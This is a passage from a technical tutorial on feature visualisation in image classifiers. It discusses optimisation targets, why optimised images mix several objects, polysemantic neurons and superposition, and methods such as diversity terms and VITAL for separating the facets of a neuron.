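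Suppose there are only two possible images, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and only two classes, "hartebeest" and "impala", both African antelopes. The target class is "hartebeest". Image A has logits of 5 for "hartebeest" and 7.2 for "impala", and image B has logits of 2 and −0.2. The probability of "hartebeest" is then 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Sampling according to Bayes' rule would produce A 31% of the time and B 69%. Weighting the prior probabilities by $\exp(z_k)$ instead would produce A almost 99% of the time, although the classifier gives A a 90% probability of being an impala.

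Nguyen and colleagues used the log probability to generate images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They suggest that raw probabilities had performed badly because of the factor $p_k$, rather than because the objective includes other classes. They found that their sampler worked better when each term had its own multiplier. In one version, the class term had a multiplier of 1, while the prior and the noise each had 0.00001. This weighted the class term far more heavily than Bayes' rule allows, so the theory justifies the form of the objective better than it describes the images they produced.

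The same Bayesian argument applies to simpler priors. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines the typical image of a class as the one that maximises $\log p_k - \lambda\|x\|^2$. The L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on an image of zeros. According to the tutorial, this kind of penalty produces class images that are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour. A Gaussian prior encodes almost nothing about what photographs look like, so the argument offers little help here.

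### Finding what separates two similar classes

Maximising one class's logit can raise a similar class's logit even more. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that an image optimised for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, because the two animals look alike. They recommend maximising the softmax or its logarithm to find what is unique to one class.

A small example shows how the objectives differ. Let $b$ be the amount of antelope body in an image and $h$ the amount of hartebeest horn, and suppose the logits are:

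- hartebeest: $3b + h$
- impala: $3b$
- car: $0$

The gradient of the hartebeest logit is always 3 for body and 1 for horn, so the image will mostly show body. The gradient of $\log p_k$ changes during the run. At $b = h = 0$ it is 1 for body and 0.67 for horn, because adding body lowers the car's probability. At $b = 2$ and $h = 0$ the car's probability is already close to zero, and the gradient is 0.004 for body and 0.50 for horn. From then on, the search adds almost only horn.

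The probability's dependence on other classes' logits, which seemed like a weakness, is useful here because the aim is to find what distinguishes the hartebeest from its rival. But if the horns alone are enough to tell the two animals apart, the resulting image may be a poor picture of a hartebeest.

A more direct target for two classes is the difference between their logits. The survey suggests something similar, maximising "impala" while minimising "hartebeest". Since

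$$z_1 - z_2 = \log \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

this target depends only on how the network divides its probability between the two classes. Any function added to all the logits cancels out, and the difference doesn't level off as $p_1$ approaches 1. It ignores all other classes, however, so a third class may end up with the highest logit. Whichever target a researcher uses, it is worth computing all the logits of the finished image to see whether the intended class came first.

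### What recent work optimises

Recent studies still mostly use logits for class images. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), a survey, repeats Simonyan and colleagues' advice to maximise the logit, along with their reasoning. Zhu and Cangelosi also used logits in 2025, arguing that a high probability doesn't guarantee a high logit. All four of their networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". MobileNet tended to fill the image with several copies of the insect.

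In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) applied the method to microscope images of human tissue. They trained linear classifiers on top of UNI, a vision transformer for pathology, one for nine types of colorectal tissue and another for eleven types of cancer. They optimised each class image in a Fourier basis for 8,192 steps. They report that raw logits gave the most coherent and recognisable images, but give no figures for the alternatives.

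Four pathologists then tried to name the class of each image. For the nine tissue types, their agreement on real images was 0.75 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. On the optimised images it fell to 0.31. Some tissues were still easy to recognise, such as fat, with its large empty-looking cells. Similar cancers were much harder to tell apart, such as gland-forming cancers of the colon, lung and prostate, whose images all showed similar glands.

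Gustav and colleagues attribute the confusion to real similarity between the cancers, and the pathologists also agreed less on real images of them. But the choice of target may have contributed, because shared glands raise a cancer's logit as readily as the details that distinguish it from other cancers. Optimising the difference between two cancers' logits could show whether the model has learned distinguishing features that don't appear in the logit images.

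## Finding out why an image mixes several objects

An optimised image may contain objects that don't belong together, even when there is little noise and the target is suitable. A well-known example is channel 55 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e. *Feature Visualization* shows several images of cats, foxes and cars for this channel, made with an extra term that favours differences between the images. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the same channel as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

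Another case comes from fc6, the first of three fully connected layers in CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The layer has 4,096 units. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) optimised an image for one of these units and got what looked like a turtle combined with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated the unit most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks.

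A mixed image has at least four possible causes, and only one of them means that the target responds to unrelated things.

### Four causes of a mixed image

**Facets of one concept.** The photographs in ImageNet's "bell pepper" class show red, green and yellow peppers, alone or in groups, whole or cut open. The objective doesn't specify which kind to draw, so one area of the image may develop into a red pepper and another into a green one. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by starting each search from an average of 15 similar photographs. This gave separate images of a single red pepper, several red peppers and green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store", the separate images showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the outside of a shop. The averaged photographs also supplied the overall colours, which partly explains why the images were cleaner. When this is the cause of a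 mixed image, all its parts are versions of the same thing.

**Repeated fragments.** The sign of this problem is copies of the same fragment, such as ostrich heads without bodies. They may appear because the gradient that raises the "ostrich" score can both strengthen an ostrich already in the image and begin drawing another. A channel objective also rewards copies. For class images, Nguyen and colleagues first smoothed heavily, which produced one blurry object in the middle, and then sharpened it with more updates at the centre than at the edges. This gave far fewer duplicates but didn't guarantee a single object.

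The sign that context caused the mix is that the object and its companion appear together in the same photographs. The standard example is the dumbbells with muscular arms that Mordvintsev and colleagues obtained in 2015. They presented such images as a way to check whether a network has learned what matters about an object, e.g. that a fork needs a handle and two to four tines but can be any colour. In a more extreme case, Nguyen and colleagues started the search for "fishing reel" from a photograph of a fish on grass, and it added more fish and no reels.

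An image may mix several objects because the target is a **polysemantic neuron**. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) uses this term for a neuron that extracts several features, which may be unrelated. Researchers also apply it to whole channels. The sign is that the objects have nothing obvious in common, appear in separate photographs, and each activate the target without the others.

Whether a neuron is polysemantic or only multifaceted depends partly on human judgement. In their glossary, Olah and colleagues class polysemantic features as a special case of multifaceted features, which respond to several different cases. A unit that responds to dog heads from any angle is multifaceted, and few people would call its cases unrelated. The cats and foxes in channel 55 could likewise count as facets of one animal face, but the cars could not.

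The causes can also occur together. For example, an image for a polysemantic channel may contain many copies of a cat face and many copies of a car.

### Why gradient ascent mixes features

A small illustration shows when a mixture gives a higher activation than a single object. Let $s_1$ be the strength of a cat in the image and $s_2$ the strength of a car, both zero or more. Suppose that a neuron adds them with weights of 1, so that its activation is $s_1 + s_2$, and that the regulariser limits the sum of the squared strengths:

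$$s_1^2 + s_2^2 = 1$$

A cat alone has a strength of 1 and gives an activation of 1. Adding a car with a strength of 0.1 only requires the cat's strength to fall to $\sqrt{1 - 0.01}$, or about 0.995, so the activation rises to about 1.095. Adding more of the car increases the activation until both strengths are $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, when the activation is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

The result changes with the limit and with the way the neuron combines the features:

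| Activation | Limit on the image | Cat alone | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1 + s_2$ | $s_1^2 + s_2^2 = 1$ | 1 | 1.41 |
| $s_1 + s_2$ | $s_1 + s_2 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\max(s_1, s_2)$ | $s_1^2 + s_2^2 = 1$ | 1 | 0.71 |
| $\max(s_1, s_2)$ | $s_1 + s_2 = 1$ | 1 | 0.5 |

A limit on squared strengths is a reasonable model of an L2 penalty or a fixed overall intensity. The calculation is the same as for the neuron with weights (3, 4), whose best image used both pixels. A limit on unsquared strengths suits objects that compete for area, if each object's contribution to the activation is proportional to its area. If the image has room for both objects at full strength, the mixture scores 2.

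The advantage of mixing grows with the number of features. With $n$ features of weight 1, and squared strengths that can sum to at most 1, an equal mix gives an activation of $\sqrt{n}$. Unequal weights also produce a mixture. If the cat has a weight of 1 and the car 0.5, the best strengths are 0.89 and 0.45, and the activation is 1.12. A faint car in the image may therefore mean that the neuron responds to cars, but less strongly than to cats.

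The layers before the neuron also affect whether the image mixes objects. Suppose the cat and car detectors each subtract 0.5 from the strength they receive and output zero if the result is negative. With a limit on the squares, the equal mix now gives 2 × (0.71 − 0.5) ≈ 0.41, and the cat alone gives 0.5. The neuron still adds its two inputs, but the cat alone now activates it more than the mixture does, because each detector responds strongly only to a clear example.

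Real networks seem to contain both situations. Nguyen and colleagues took two photographs from different groups within a class, such as close-ups of ostrich heads and ostriches seen from afar, and made eight blends between them. Starting from these blends, the search usually produced one kind of picture or the other rather than a hybrid, so each facet seems to have its own peak for those class units. The result for peppers was less clear, because a blend of a stuffed and a cut-open pepper led to a whole pepper with inconsistent colours. Units in fc6 and the next layer, fc7, often seemed to combine very different objects, perhaps partly because a fully connected unit can add up evidence from different parts of the image.

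In the illustration, the effect of the starting image depends on how the neuron combines its two features. When the neuron adds them and the sum of their squares is limited, any start with a positive amount of either feature leads to the same equal mix. When the neuron takes the larger one, only that feature receives a gradient, so a start at (0.6, 0.5) leads to a cat and a start at (0.5, 0.6) leads to a car.

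### Superposition

Researchers most often explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, the idea that a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction, a weighted combination of neurons, and the directions overlap. A single neuron therefore takes part in several features and responds to all of them (summarised in Gupta and Kumar, 2025, *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*). Elhage and others developed the theory in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

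The following made-up layer has four neurons and stores six features. Each feature switches on a different pair of neurons:

| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, every neuron in one layer is polysemantic. Neuron A responds to cats, cars and violins, and neuron B responds to cats but not to cars or violins. A neuron in the next layer can still detect cats by adding A and B, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. A cat gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A car gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the other four features also give 0 or less before the ReLU. Similar neurons can recover the other five features.

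This works only when one feature is present at a time. If a cat and a mushroom appear together, all four neurons have an activation of 1, and the detectors for all six features give 1. The layer therefore loses little by sharing neurons between features that rarely occur together, and it can represent many more features, since 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. More generally, Olah and colleagues note that a space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

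Optimising neuron A produces the kind of image that this code handles badly. With a limit on the sum of the squared amounts, the best image contains a cat, a car and a violin in equal amounts, which gives neuron A an activation of 1.73. That image would also trigger the detectors for clocks, dogs and mushrooms, none of which it contains. A mixed image can therefore show correctly what activates the neuron but still be a poor guide to what the layer normally represents.

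The best-known evidence from a real network is a car detector in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4c, which Olah and colleagues traced through the weights. The detector responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the connections spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and no neuron detects cars as purely. The network had already separated cars from other things, so the later mixing can't be due to a failure to tell them apart. This is a strong argument against that explanation, but it rests on one feature in one network.

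### Rival explanations

Superposition is still a hypothesis, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, discusses it as one. Some definitions make it sound more settled. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines polysemanticity as one neuron encoding multiple features to cope with a limited number of neurons, which makes the proposed cause part of the definition. It is safer to use "polysemantic" only to describe what a neuron responds to and leave the cause open.

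*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, also makes this distinction. A layer can have polysemantic neurons without being short of space. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with three concepts and three neurons. The first concept might have the activations (0.5, −3, 2), and the other two might be similar mixtures. Every neuron then helps represent all three concepts, although there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. The network's outputs would be the same as with one neuron per concept, provided the next layer's weights changed to match. Non-linear functions such as GELU act on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to have a clear meaning but doesn't remove all the mixing.

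The overlap might also arise by accident during training. If training assigned each of 100 features to one of 1,000 neurons at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. About five pairs would share one, even though at least 900 neurons would remain free. Gupta and Kumar mention that noise during training or an L1 penalty, which pushes many values to zero, can produce polysemantic neurons for reasons unrelated to capacity. They cite a 1995 paper by Bishop on training with noise, but this is thin evidence because it predates the study of polysemantic neurons in deep networks. The car detector doesn't rule out accidents, because it shows that the network could represent cars separately but not why the next layer stopped doing so.

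If mixing saves space, features that share a neuron should rarely appear in the same photograph, and widening the layer enough should remove most of the mixing. If the sharing is accidental, it should not depend on which features appear together, and some of it should remain even when the layer has spare neurons.

A third possibility is that the neuron responds to a broader concept that the researcher has missed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that "something underwater" may best describe what the turtle and diver neuron responds to. They also suggest that their groups of photographs might have been too mixed, and that a finer grouping would have produced separate images of turtles, divers, whales and sharks. They used two heat-map methods to find which parts of the photographs activated the neuron, but the results were inconclusive.

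If the underwater reading is right, the unit should respond to a coral reef or a jellyfish, and respond less to a turtle on a beach or a diver standing on a boat. Anyone with the network could check this. If empty blue water is enough to activate the unit, it may not detect any object at all. A broad concept is plausible, since Ghiasi and colleagues reported a CLIP unit that seemed to respond to death in general.

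Olah and colleagues reject the explanation that channel 55 responds to a single feature shared by different objects. The optimised images contain the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts. If the channel responded only to some subtle property common to all of them, nothing would push the optimisation to produce these particular details. The argument is good but incomplete, because *Feature Visualization* concedes that forcing the images to differ can itself add unrelated details such as eyes. The photographs that activate the channel are independent evidence that it responds to several kinds of object.

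*What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory article, describes a more direct test. If a neuron that responds to cats and cars were responding to sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. According to the article, researchers have run such experiments and found that only cats and cars activated the neuron. This is a second-hand summary, so it adds only modest support.

### Measuring how mixed neurons are

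Examples of polysemantic neurons are easy to find. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* reports that Dreyer found a neuron in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 that responds to lipstick and wild boars. A second neuron in the same layer responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground, and a third to hedge mazes and toy terriers. Clock faces and combination locks both have round dials, so they could be facets of one concept, but the birds are hard to fit into it. These examples show that polysemantic neurons exist, but not how common they are.

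A percentage would need a rule for when two things count as unrelated, and researchers have no agreed rule. Recent studies therefore tend to score how mixed the neurons of a layer are. The Polysemanticity Index of Gupta and Kumar does this for every channel in the last two stages of ResNet-50, layer3 and layer4. For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches with the highest activations from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and used CLIP to turn each patch into a vector. They then sorted the vectors into two to five groups and computed three scores:

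- how clearly the groups are separated from one another
- how well the groups match the photographs' class labels
- how clearly each group matches one text description better than the next best

They compared each of the three scores with a version that should contain no structure, rescaled it so that 0.5 means chance level, and multiplied the results. The index is therefore about 0.125 at chance level and at most 1. The median channel in layer4 scored higher than three quarters of the channels in layer3. Most high-scoring channels in layer4 had two or three groups of patches. In channel 1680, for instance, 54% of the patches showed column-like structures and 46% showed foliage.

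These results call for caution for three reasons. For the first score, Gupta and Kumar compare the vectors with randomly rotated copies. Rotation preserves all distances between the vectors, so the copies contain the same groups as the original, and the comparison can't detect those groups. The paper also gives two very different figures for how well the whole index separates real channels in layer4 from chance. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the table gives 0.987 and the text 0.599. The ranking of channels is also unstable, as the rankings from 40 and 50 patches per channel had a correlation of only about 0.42.

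The difference between the layers may have another explanation. Two of the three scores reward groups that match a class or a short description, and deeper channels respond to things that are easier to name, so layer4 could score higher for this reason alone. The index also counts dog faces and dog legs as distinct, so it measures facets together with unrelated features. Nguyen and colleagues had already seen facets become more varied with depth in their network, with no clear differences in the first two layers, slight differences in pose and colour from the third, and very different kinds of picture in later ones.

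Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the groups matter to the network. For ten high-scoring channels in layer4, they replaced the most active patch of an image. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range, while a patch from the channel's other group lowered it. The drop is odd for a polysemantic channel, which should respond strongly to both groups. The area around the pasted patch may have mattered, because it came from an image in the first group.

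In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) studied DINOv2, a vision transformer. They used the model's own representation of images to score how similar each neuron's most activating images were to one another. The original neurons scored 36.2. The researchers then split each neuron into parts whose activations add up exactly to the original activation, and the parts scored 64.85. Unit 28, for example, split into two parts, and unit 286 into four.

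Their second measure, which also covers weak activations, scores how well a one-concept description of each unit predicts its activation across all the images. The score was 10.49 for the original neurons and 34.09 for the parts. A single concept evidently describes most neurons in that layer poorly, and separating the causes of activation helps. Many descriptions still predict the parts badly, so mixing is probably not the only problem. Bağcı and colleagues warn that such scores may not fully capture whether a unit represents one concept.

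The result may also not apply to other layers. This layer computes 768 outputs from 3,072 inputs, so features may be more crowded there than elsewhere in the model. Mixing may be common in language models too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and others, in which neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

Together, these results show that we can't safely assume a neuron has a single meaning, but they don't establish what fraction of neurons are polysemantic in image models generally.

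### A test procedure

Suppose an image seems to combine a cat and a car. Four checks, in order of effort, can narrow down the cause.

1. **Run the search again from several random starts.** If the target is a channel, optimise a single neuron as well, to rule out repeated fragments. If one run gives a cat and another a car, each probably has its own peak. If every run gives the same mixture, the target probably adds the two. Agreement between runs doesn't exclude further objects, however. Nguyen and colleagues started one search in a hidden layer from a photocopier and another from a truck, and both ended with a yellow dog.

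2. **Look at photographs over the whole range of activation.** If cats usually give an activation of 10 and cars 6, the nine most active photographs may all show cats. It helps to divide the range into, say, ten equal bands and view a random sample from each. For a target with one meaning, weaker activations should come from poorer examples of the same thing. When Olah and colleagues examined neurons that detect curves, the moderately active photographs showed less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle. A new kind of object in the middle bands suggests a second meaning. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that their index may miss such cases, because it uses only the highest activations.

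3. **Sort the active photographs into groups.** Check whether the cat and the car appear in the same photographs or in different ones, because context requires them to appear together. Some grouping methods, such as k-means, always return as many groups as the user requests, even for a target with one meaning. The silhouette score gives a rough check. For each photograph, let $a$ be the average distance to its own group and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other group. The score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, so distances of 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.6, while overlapping groups give values near zero.

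4. **Show each object to the network alone.** Cut out the cat and the car, place each on several plain backgrounds at the same size, and record the activation before the ReLU. Then show both together. The backgrounds without any object and a few unrelated objects provide a baseline. To test a proposed broader concept, add things that belong to it but have not appeared so far.

The groups in the third check depend on how the researcher compares the photographs. CLIP will separate a cat from a car even if the target responds to shine in both. Bağcı and colleagues instead compare what caused the activation, by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by its weight to the target. This gives a list of contributions for each photograph. Suppose the previous layer has detectors for whiskers, car windows and shine. If their contributions are (3, 0, 1) for a cat and (0, 3, 1) for a car, the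 lists have a cosine similarity of 0.1, so the target responds to the two photographs for mostly different reasons. If the lists are (0.5, 0, 3) and (0, 0.5, 3), the similarity is 0.97, and the target is probably responding to shine in both.

A neuron isn't necessarily polysemantic if different earlier neurons activate it for different images, because those images may still show one concept. For example, Olah and colleagues found that GoogLeNet detects dog heads facing left and right along separate paths, which inhibit each other, before later neurons combine them.

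The results to expect for each cause are:

| Cause | Photographs that activate the target | Each object shown alone |
|---|---|---|
| Facets of one concept | Variants of the same thing, often in separate photographs | Each variant activates the target |
| Repeated fragments | One kind of object, often a single copy | One copy activates the target, and more copies may raise the activation |
| Context | The object and its companion, usually together | The object activates the target, and the companion does so only if the network relies on it |
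| Polysemantic neuron | Unrelated objects in separate photographs | Each object activates the target, but other examples of a proposed shared concept don't |

A cut-out may produce a weak response because of its sharp outline or plain background, even if the target responds strongly to the same object in a photograph. Covering the object in an original photograph gives a second estimate of its effect. If the activation stays high when a plain patch hides the car, something else in that photograph was responsible for it.

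## Separating the views that one target responds to

When a target responds to several kinds of input, one image is unlikely to represent it well. Researchers have therefore tried to keep the same target and make a separate image for each kind of input. They choose the starting image, add a term to the objective, or copy the activations of selected photographs instead of maximising the target.

### Starting from an average of similar photographs

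Nguyen and colleagues sorted photographs into groups and started one search from each group. For an ImageNet class, their algorithm has six steps:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through CaffeNet and record the 4,096 activations of each in fc7, the last hidden layer.
2. Reduce each list of 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the photographs differ most.
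3. Place the photographs on a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
4. Divide the plane into 10 groups with k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points.
5. Average the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest to each centre.
6. Run gradient ascent on the class logit from each average, with smoothing and random shifts against noise.

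The network and the objective are the same in all ten runs, so only the starting image can steer the search towards a particular facet. Nguyen and colleagues report that starting from an average of 15 photographs worked better than starting from a single photograph or an average of 50, 100 or 200, but they don't show the comparison.

The ten images for "bell pepper" included yellow peppers as well as the separate red and green ones mentioned earlier. A group of stuffed peppers did not lead to an image with stuffing. For "grocery store", CaffeNet classified two of the images of produce as "custard apple" and "fig", and ranked "grocery store" second. This can happen because the search raised the "grocery store" logit without lowering any other. These classifications also fit the training photographs, many of which show little except fruit or vegetables.

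Hidden units have no class of their own, so for each one Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 photographs out of 50,000 that activated it most. When they selected photographs for class units in the same way, some groups contained the wrong objects. One group for the "ostrich" unit consisted mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, but a search that started from the average of that group produced images of ostriches. A group of photographs that activate a unit therefore does not establish a facet, because the unit may respond only weakly or to some detail the photographs share.

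It is unclear why an average works so well as a starting point. It may provide a rough layout of colours that the search fills in, or it may contain faint copies of all 15 photographs, of which the search recovers one or two. Nguyen and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation. The search often did not follow the outlines still visible in the average, and the cheeseburger and milk can came out smaller than they appeared in the average.

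### What the blended starts imply about mixing

When Nguyen and colleagues started the search from a blend of two photographs, it usually settled on one facet instead of a hybrid. They also ran the search from each of the two photographs unblended.

With ostriches, even these searches kept only the general type of picture, redrawing the birds and adding more of them. With fishing reels, one photograph showed a fisherman in front of water and the other a fish on grass. The images did not always switch from one facet to the other where expected. Near the fisherman's end of the series, the first two images showed a close-up of a reel, and the fisherman appeared only from the third.

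For these classes, a hybrid of the two facets at the same place in the image doesn't seem to be a stable peak, because a search that started halfway between them didn't stay there. A mixed class image can therefore result from a search that didn't converge on one facet, and a better starting image may fix it.

However, a blend lays one photograph over the other, so it doesn't test whether two facets can develop side by side, as Nguyen and colleagues suspect they do when a search starts from noise.

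The pepper results show another limit. Optimisation produced a whole pepper whether it started from a stuffed pepper, a cut-open one or a blend of the two. Nguyen and colleagues offer three explanations. The facets may share so many features, such as shiny skin, that the starting image has little influence. The network may never have learned to connect stuffing with peppers. Or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that most starting images lead to them. Only the second explanation would mean that the unit ignores stuffing, so a missing facet is weak evidence about what the network has learned.

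Changing the starting image helped least with the units in fc6 and fc7. For the unit that responds to turtles and divers, searches that started from an average of human faces or of cars still ended in something like a turtle with goggles. Nguyen and colleagues also tried penalising images whose fc7 activations moved far from those of the starting image, but this brought no improvement in early experiments. If a neuron adds up its features and the mixture gives the highest activation, most starting images will lead to it.

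### Drawing one object in the centre

Separate starts don't prevent repeated fragments, such as several lighthouses in an image for "beacon". Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, centre-biased regularisation, first settles on one blurry object and then sharpens it without leaving room for others. It runs in five phases:

| Phase | Iterations | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | Heavy smoothing and long steps on an image 227 pixels wide |
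| 2 | 150 | Less smoothing and shorter steps, image enlarged to 272 pixels |
| 3 | 150 | Least smoothing and shortest steps, image enlarged to 327 pixels |
| 4 | 30 | Updates only near the centre |
| 5 | 10 | Updates anywhere, to even out the sharpness |

The network accepts only 227 by 227 pixels, so it receives larger images one window at a time. In the early phases, the program keeps these windows near the middle. For "milk can", this produced a single can with no surroundings. When the program also started from an average photograph with a blurry brown surface, the result was a can on a table. But starting from an average photograph already tended to produce centred objects, and also keeping the early windows near the middle brought no substantial improvement.

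The technique assumes that the image should show one object. This suits most ImageNet classes, because their photographs usually show one central object. It would be misleading for a unit that responds to crowds, because an image of a single person would reflect the regulariser rather than the unit's preference.

### Rewarding differences between images

Olah and colleagues judged that diverse starts had "limited success", and proposed a method in *Feature Visualization* that needs no photographs. It optimises several images at once and adds a diversity term that rewards them for being different. The term compares the images through their activations in one layer, which the program first summarises in a Gram matrix:

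$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}[x,y,i] \cdot \text{layer}[x,y,j]$$

Each entry measures how strongly channels $i$ and $j$ are active at the same positions. The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity between these matrices, summed over all pairs of images:

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\| \, \|\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\|}$$

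Here $\mathrm{vec}$ flattens a matrix into one long list. The search maximises $C$ together with the target's activations. Four images give 12 terms, so $C$ is −12 if all their Gram matrices are identical and 0 if no two have anything in common.

Suppose a layer has only two positions and two channels, one for fur and one for eyes. Image A has fur and an eye on the left, image B has both on the right, and image C has fur on the left and an eye on the right. With all activations equal to 1, the matrices are

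$$G_A = G_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A and B have a similarity of 1, and A and C have a similarity of 0.71. The matrix sums over positions, so moving the whole pattern across the image does not lower the similarity. To lower it, the search has to change which features occur or which occur together.

For unit 143 of layer mixed4a, ordinary optimisation produced an image with two eyes and only downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves. Olah and colleagues found from these images that the unit responds mainly to fur. For unit 9 of mixed5a, optimisation with the diversity term produced images of several types of ball.

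The diversity term can also add things that don't raise the target's activation. Suppose two identical images each activate the target at 10, and adding an eye to one of them lowers its activation to 9.5 and their similarity from 1 to 0.7. The formula counts each pair twice, so $C$ rises by 0.6. If the diversity term has a weight of 1, this gain is larger than the 0.5 loss in activation, so the search keeps the eye. This could explain the stray eyes that Olah and colleagues saw.

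They also found that the images could differ in unnatural ways. One might want footballs in one image and golf or tennis balls in another, but the term rewards any difference, so each image may still mix these kinds of ball. They expect methods based on photographs to split such features more naturally, but these methods may be less useful for predicting how the network behaves on other data. Diverse images are therefore a good source of guesses about a target, which one can then test using photographs.

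### Asking for a chosen theme

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) wanted to choose which kind of image the optimisation produced. They studied convolutional versions of CLIP, whose neurons can respond to the same subject presented in very different ways. For example, a happiness neuron responds both to smiles and to images of words like "joy". An ordinary optimised image might show only one of these or a confusing mixture.

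Their method, faceted feature visualisation, starts with a collection of images on one theme, such as faces, text, logos or buildings. They train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to tell these images from ordinary photographs by the activations of an earlier layer. The probe's weights $w$ show which activations are typical of the theme. The search then maximises

$$f(g(x)) + w^\top \bigl(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\bigr)$$

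where $g(x)$ is the activations of the earlier layer, $f$ computes the target's activation from them, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The first term is the usual objective. The second rewards activations that fit the theme and also raise the target.

A linear example shows why the gradient $\nabla f$ matters. Suppose the earlier layer detects smiles ($s$), the word "joy" ($j$) and hair ($h$), and the happiness neuron computes $2s + 2j$. A probe for faces might have weights of 1 for smiles, −1 for the word "joy" and 1 for hair.

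| Objective | Result |
|---|---|
| Target alone | $2s + 2j$ |
| Target plus $w^\top g$ | $3s + j + h$ |
| Target plus $w^\top (g \odot \nabla f)$ | $4s$ |

The simpler sum $w^\top g$ adds hair to the image, although hair has no effect on the neuron. The full objective leaves hair out because its gradient is 0, and it also removes the reward for the word. Goh and colleagues found that including the gradient gave far better images, which they also attribute to filtering out irrelevant activations. They report that using the same product in the diversity term dramatically improved those images too, which suggests that filtering would reduce stray details there as well. They give no measurements for either comparison.

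With faces as the theme, the images for CLIP's emotion neurons showed smiles, crying and wide-eyed shock. But the probe can make an image look like a face even when the neuron has little to do with faces, so it helps to compare the neuron's activation on that image with its activation on an ordinary optimised image. Researchers can also find only the themes they have collected images for. Goh and colleagues had trouble getting feature visualisation to work on the largest CLIP models and don't know why.

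### Matching real activations

*VITAL* changes the image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of a set of reference images, with no reward for a high activation of the target. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of that class. For an inner neuron, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, taken from different photographs.

The method compares distributions by sorting. Suppose a channel has four positions, and the sorted activations of the reference photographs average 0, 0, 2 and 6, so the pattern is usually strong in one place. An optimised image with four copies of the pattern might have the activations (8, 6, 5, 7). The program gives the highest position the highest reference value and so on down, which sets the goal to (6, 0, 0, 2). The loss is the mean squared difference:

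$$\frac{(8-6)^2 + (6-0)^2 + (5-0)^2 + (7-2)^2}{4} = 22.5$$

Reducing this loss weakens three of the copies strongly and the fourth only a little. A channel objective would have strengthened all four.

Matching alone would also copy the background. If most photographs of a bird's beak contain grass, the grass channels will be active in the references. For inner neurons, *VITAL* therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target before matching. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the target, dividing its activation among the neurons that contributed to it. A grass activation of 8 with a relevance of 0 becomes 0, so matching no longer pushes the image towards grass. If the neuron relies on grass, the relevance will be higher and some grass should remain.

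For classes, the relevance weighting is optional and can remove parts that people expect. With the weighting, the image for "agaric", a type of mushroom, showed mainly the cap. This may be closer to what the network uses, but a mushroom without a stem is harder for people to recognise.

#### Measured results

The main test used three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For ResNet50, the results were:

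| Images | ResNet50 assigns the intended class | CLIP assigns the intended class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | n/a | 69.1% | n/a |
| *VITAL* | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
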